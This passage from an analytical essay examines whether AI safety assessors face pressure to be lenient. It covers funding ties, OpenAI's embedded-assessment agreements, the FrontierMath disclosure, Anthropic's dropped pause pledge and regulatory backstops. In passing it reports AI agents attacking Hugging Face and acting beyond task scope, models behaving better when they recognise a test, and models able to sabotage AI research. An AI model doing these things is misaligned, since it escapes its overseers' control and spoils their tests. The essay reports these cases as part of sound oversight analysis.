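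Depending on one certifier also means that its errors do more harm. A sole certifier that fell behind could delay every new product, and one that favoured established companies could keep out a better competitor. An agency that licenses several certifiers can replace a bad one more easily, if the others have enough staff to take its clients. Europe's shortage of notified bodies suggests that regulators need to plan for this spare capacity before withdrawing licences.

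### What a licensing authority has to see

A government can keep several certifiers and still remove much of the advantage of being lenient by assigning certifiers to clients, as in Gujarat. If it lets clients choose, as in a regulatory market, it needs to know which certifiers are becoming lenient while there is still time to stop the others from following.

Pass rates can be a misleading measure of how strict a certifier is. S&P attracted better insurers because it was strict, and a strict certifier with careful clients might pass a larger share of them than a lenient certifier with careless ones. Bennett and colleagues could compare garages because they had millions of tests and detailed information about each car. An authority with only a few dozen clients to study would have to examine the certifiers' work directly.

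The most reliable method is to repeat some of that work without warning. Suppose a strict certifier misses 10 percent of serious faults and a lenient one misses 40 percent. If the authority finds 20 serious faults among a certifier's clients and investigates any certifier that missed at least five, it will catch the lenient one about 95 percent of the time and wrongly suspect the strict one about 4 percent of the time. If it finds only five faults and investigates any certifier that missed at least two, those rates become about 66 percent and 8 percent. Officials can add to a small sample by planting faults themselves, much as the reporters did with the fake hip.

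The authority also needs a record of every application, refusal, withdrawal and change of certifier, together with the findings that preceded each one, because a public list of certificates would not show which clients switched after criticism. If eight of ten clients leave one certifier after a critical draft report and all eight soon pass with another, officials should recheck those eight first.

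Finally, officials have to act on what they find before other certifiers decide to copy the lenient one.

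## Are AI standard-setters and auditors under the same pressures?

Gujarat's auditors depended on fees from the factories they inspected. Some of the best-known organizations that assess AI refuse money from AI companies, so the simplest version of the sceptics' argument does not apply to them. But only the companies can give them the access they need to unreleased models, internal records and staff.

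By December 2026, published contracts and announcements had documented this dependence fairly well. No known study has measured whether AI auditors are lenient, so any judgement about this is an inference from their incentives and a few reports.

### Who pays the assessors

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as money or as credits for using its models, though some decline. It also says that payment never depends on the results. Illinois's audit law likewise prohibits payment that depends on the results.

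METR and Transluce are both nonprofits. METR has said that it runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it uses free model access and computing credits from them. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is accepting no payment for its latest work at the company, but that OpenAI will pay for computing and provide equipment and desks.

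Irregular and Goodfire have investors to satisfy. Irregular, which tests models for dangerous hacking abilities, announced $80 million in venture funding in 2025. Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its investors include Anthropic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. A company that might sell itself to a client has a reason to stay on good terms with that client, regardless of what it earns from each assessment.

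Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive their developers, has had several kinds of customer. By 2024, it had a contract with the British government's AI Safety Institute to develop tests for deception, and had tested an OpenAI product before release. It now also offers a tool called Watcher, whose possible buyers include AI developers.

AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, does no audits itself. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Its donors include current and former employees of AI companies, but no executives. Another donor is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes AI standards and wants auditors to check whether companies meet them. AVERI therefore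 has little reason to please AI developers, but at least one of its funders would benefit if auditing grew.

Donations protect assessors from client pressure but may not cover their costs. AVERI's fundraising goal comes to $6.5 million a year, while Thomas's estimate implies that 200 good AI engineers would cost about $200 million a year.

### The late disclosure about FrontierMath

The best-documented funding conflict in AI testing concerns a mathematics benchmark, not a safety audit. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and their solutions. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models.

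Epoch mentioned OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper at about the time of that announcement, but the arrangement became widely known only in January 2025. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the institute should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

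There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke this promise or that Epoch helped it get a better score. The public version of o3 solved only about 10 percent of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That version was different from the one OpenAI tested in December, and Epoch used a newer set of problems, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, Epoch published a result that its funder can't have welcomed.

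The documented fault was the secrecy. People who read about the December score could not allow for a conflict of interest they didn't know about. A rule requiring assessors to disclose their funders, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, would have dealt with that problem with little effort.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outside testers had usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. That July, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem behind the attack had arisen much earlier in development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests so close to release could not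 have caught it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the company's first four assessors. Each has a different task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and employees | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for any redactions of confidential information |
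| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results | Saved versions of the model and records of its training, tests and monitoring | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and many test records | A report on released models only |
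| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more information. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to the broadcaster that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages.

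Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI replied to its critics that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

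Publication terms have improved. The contracts OpenAI quoted in 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing and treated what they learned from unreleased models as confidential. METR (2025) disclosed that it needed OpenAI's approval to publish a review of the company's methods for testing an open model. Under the 2026 agreement, as thezvi quotes it, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

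This right is useful but limited. If Apollo reports that OpenAI removed evidence for three conclusions, readers will know to be careful, but they won't know how serious the evidence was. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is more serious. Apollo Research expects some of the worst loss-of-control risks to arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

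The committee does have some influence. Its chair testified that it twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and met no resistance, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But the group says the public has few details of when or why this happened, so outsiders can't tell how the committee would respond to a damning report from Transluce.

Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Such a check would be one of the main parts of an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it. OpenAI's assessors will see much more than earlier outside testers did, but most of their work is still closer to testing models than to auditing the company.

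### When access works like a fee

An assessor that takes no money from AI developers can still lose a great deal of funding by offending one. Suppose a nonprofit receives $10 million a year in donations, a third of it from donors who give because the nonprofit can examine unreleased models. If a major developer shuts it out and those donors leave, it loses about $3.3 million a year. Donors might instead reward it for its honesty, and nobody knows which response is more common.

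In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the power to design an evaluation from control over the computing, data, funding and model access it needs. They count a donor's grant as under the evaluator's control during the funded period, but credits from a provider as only partly so. In the cases they studied, evaluators who designed a test without controlling these resources were at most partly independent.

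Those cases were twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes, and none was an audit of a frontier developer. But the situation is similar enough to be worrying, because although Transluce controls its methods and its report, OpenAI controls the computers, the models and the length of the visit.

Employees may also feel pressure. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, later accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from its promise of employee-like access. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

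Apollo has also collaborated with OpenAI on research for some time, including tests of training methods meant to prevent models from scheming. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents this work as a foundation for the new assessment. The collaboration probably makes Apollo's staff better at finding problems, because they understand the methods, but it could also make them slower to conclude that those methods have failed. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing systems they materially helped to design, but testing a system is not the same as designing it.

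### A handful of buyers

New York's emissions garages competed for millions of car owners, but only a few companies buy assessments of frontier models. Having so few customers makes leniency more attractive to AI auditors.

A small market also makes switching easier to notice. Many journalists would report that OpenAI had replaced METR with an unknown firm, whereas none would report that a driver had switched garages. OpenAI would also have to explain the change to people who follow AI safety closely. This gives some protection against obvious auditor shopping, but less against a developer that doesn't invite an assessor back.

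Developers can choose their assessors, and will still be able to under Illinois's compulsory audits. But OpenAI does not seem to have chosen its first assessors for leniency, and even thezvi calls them credible partners. Lerner and Tirole's theory helps explain why. Approval is useful only if people believe it, and people who worry about AI would not believe an assessor with no record of criticizing it.

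The theory also suggests that a developer could choose a strict assessor and give it an easy or narrow question. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. OpenAI may have had practical reasons for starting with one training run, but however well METR examined that run, the public would learn nothing about the others.

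Assessors have some bargaining power too, because few organizations have both the skills and a good reputation. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*. An assessor that relies on donations can refuse more easily than one that pays its staff from client fees.

Assessors would have more power if every respected one refused to work below the same minimum terms, because a developer would then gain much less by negotiating with each separately. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an independent assessment. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. So far, OpenAI's four agreements differ a good deal.

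### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Competition among developers can weaken the rules they write for themselves, even if every auditor is strict. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 a new version dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

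Anthropic's main reason was that if one company stopped, others would keep developing the technology. Less careful developers would then set the pace, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish plans for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models.

This is close to a race to the bottom among regulated firms. The change and the company's reasoning are public, but competition may not have been the only cause, because a company may also find an old promise inconvenient for other reasons. A pause by one developer might indeed do little good if the others carried on.

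Anthropic needed nobody's permission to make the change. Under Braithwaite's model, the company could have proposed a weaker rule, but a public agency would have had to approve it. An auditor couldn't have prevented the change, because an auditor checks whether a company follows its own rules, including any it has just weakened.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the same argument. If it adopted a costly rule, any of its three founders could object that the rule only helped developers outside the Authority. A law covering every developer in a country would remove this objection for domestic competitors, but not for foreign ones.

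AI developers sometimes hold back a model despite competition. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to an earlier ITPro report that OpenAI would not release its next Astra model because the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. That decision followed months of embarrassing incidents, which had made a careless release more damaging for OpenAI, so a developer with no recent scandal might have decided differently.

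### Why a lenient test is hard to recognize

The engineers in Gujarat could recheck an audit by taking their own readings from the same chimney and comparing them, but an official who wants to recheck an AI assessment first has to decide what a correct test would be.

Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper that identifies several weaknesses in common tests. Many check whether a model refuses a single harmful question. A model might refuse at first but help after several more messages, so Anthropic recommends simulating a whole conversation and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

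An assessor's choice of test can make a large difference to the result. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5 percent of requests, each answer is independent of the others, and any harmful answer means the model fails the test. The model would pass 95 percent of one-question tests but only about 60 percent of ten-question tests. An assessor who wanted to please the developer could choose the shorter test, report the result accurately and defend the choice as common practice.

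Assessors increasingly use other AI models to score the answers, which can introduce more errors. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that these judges can overlook harmful information or give higher scores to long answers or to models from the company that made the judge. When Anthropic tested a model's ability to judge research proposals on AI safety, the model agreed with experienced researchers in only 60 percent of cases.

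A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo refused to provide a formal assessment after seeing this problem. The model had often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo would have needed to do further work to learn much from its behaviour. Apollo could have issued a clean report based on the good behaviour it saw, and few outsiders could have shown it was wrong.

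There is little agreement on which tools and measures AI auditors should use. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that AI auditing lacks the standard ones that financial auditors have. It also finds that AI companies often keep incomplete records, so auditors may miss problems that nobody wrote down.

Developers are helping to define good testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes recommendations that the company hoped would inform emerging standards. OpenAI's researchers know a lot about how evaluations go wrong, so it would be a mistake to ignore their advice. But if no public body develops its own methods, a company's advice on testing its own products could become the standard by default.

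Lack of time is another problem. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. They disclosed this, but a less honest team could have overlooked something on purpose and blamed the lack of time and the unreliable tools.

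Assessors also make mistakes. OpenAI (2026) reported that in tests by two outside partners, the configuration and controls let models act beyond the intended boundaries. Several other incidents in 2026 arose during misconfigured third-party tests. These are failures of competence more than leniency, but both the tester and the developer may prefer not to disclose them.

All of this makes false reports harder to discover, which lowers the expected cost of a false report in the auditor's calculation. Suppose a false report would cost an assessor $20 million if exposed, but outsiders can expose only one in fifty because the others look like reasonable choices of method. The expected cost of a false report is $400,000. The assessor might still be strict out of conscience or commitment to a mission, but fear of discovery would add little incentive.

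### The backstop in December 2026

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is the most specific federal arrangement, but it is voluntary. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord.

On 3 December, officials met the companies and set dates for parts of it. CNA reports the following milestones:

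- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing internal controls. The controls are meant to ensure that models do not enter digital systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

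Companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards, so an auditor could start work without a fixed standard to apply. CNA's report mentions no government approval of the auditors or the standards, and no penalty for missing a date. Companies would be embarrassed if they ignored a public promise to the president, but they could keep operating because they don't need a licence.

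The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine for these developers is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with at most $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois.

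According to Kahn, the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, also says that companies should give external evaluators free access to test models that could pose systemic risks. If the Commission repeats some of those evaluations with its own experts, it could provide the independent check that made such a difference in Gujarat. It is too early to know how often it will do this, because its powers are new. The SEC's record with FINRA is a reason to judge the Commission by the inspections it carries out rather than by its formal powers.

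American authorities are mostly investigating after the event. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency had opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry does not mean that any of them broke the law. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a developer that made false claims about its safety tests.

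California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI will be able to contest these allegations in court.

The suit could matter for assessors even if the state loses, because a court can compel a company to produce internal messages and records that OpenAI's assessors are not allowed to see. If those documents revealed a danger that an earlier assessment had missed, the assessor's reputation could suffer. A real chance of that would make a false report riskier for an assessor.

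None of these authorities supervises American AI assessors the way the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises accountants. Developers will not have to use the auditors California approves under SB 813. For now, a lenient assessor faces more risk from critics and journalists than from a regulator.

### Where AI differs from the older cases

The strongest reason to expect strictness is that many of today's assessors chose this work because they worry about AI, and they could often earn more at AI companies. They have also published unwelcome findings. Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was more capable of sabotaging AI research than previous models and outperformed human baselines. Transluce contradicted the idea that it had employee-like access three days before OpenAI announced the program, which an auditor anxious to please its client would have been unlikely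 to do.

A mission does not fully protect assessors from bias. People who believe that their presence inside a developer makes the world safer have a reason to stay, and may decide to soften a sentence so that they can see the next model. Their worries could also lead them to report a danger on weak evidence. A second assessor with different funders could help detect either bias, but OpenAI has given its four assessors mostly different tasks.

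Public attention also helps. Few people watched Gujarat's auditors, whereas researchers and reporters were criticizing the terms of OpenAI's agreements within a day of the announcement. But attention is greatest after a scandal, and the public can't scrutinize a training run that no outsider saw. Most readers will also judge an assessor by how tough its report sounds rather than how hard its test was to pass.

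Developers could be encouraged to police one another if one company's failure damages them all, as happened with nuclear utilities. ITPro reports that the Hugging Face attack led to a wave of admissions of similar problems elsewhere. The promises of embedded evaluators soon followed, so the scandal evidently put pressure on more than one company.

The comparison with nuclear power is only partly valid. Unlike most of those utilities, AI developers compete for the same customers. And no law like the one for reactor owners makes Anthropic or Google pay for a disaster that OpenAI causes. Each developer may therefore fear an industry-wide disaster and still hope to gain by moving first.

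The nonprofits that dominate AI assessment today seem less likely than Gujarat's auditors to knowingly report something false. They take little or no money from the companies they assess, and their reputations depend on critics who would welcome evidence of a cover-up. The pressures on them are more likely to produce honest reports that address narrow questions and lack important evidence.

That may change as auditing becomes a business. Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require audits every year from 2028. Brundage told Kahn that accounting and testing firms could enter the market, or that new companies might start up. Those firms would depend on fees from a few developers, and many of their employees would have joined for reasons other than worry about AI. Unless the law also changes who chooses the auditors and who rechecks their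 work, their position would be much closer to that of the auditors in Gujarat.
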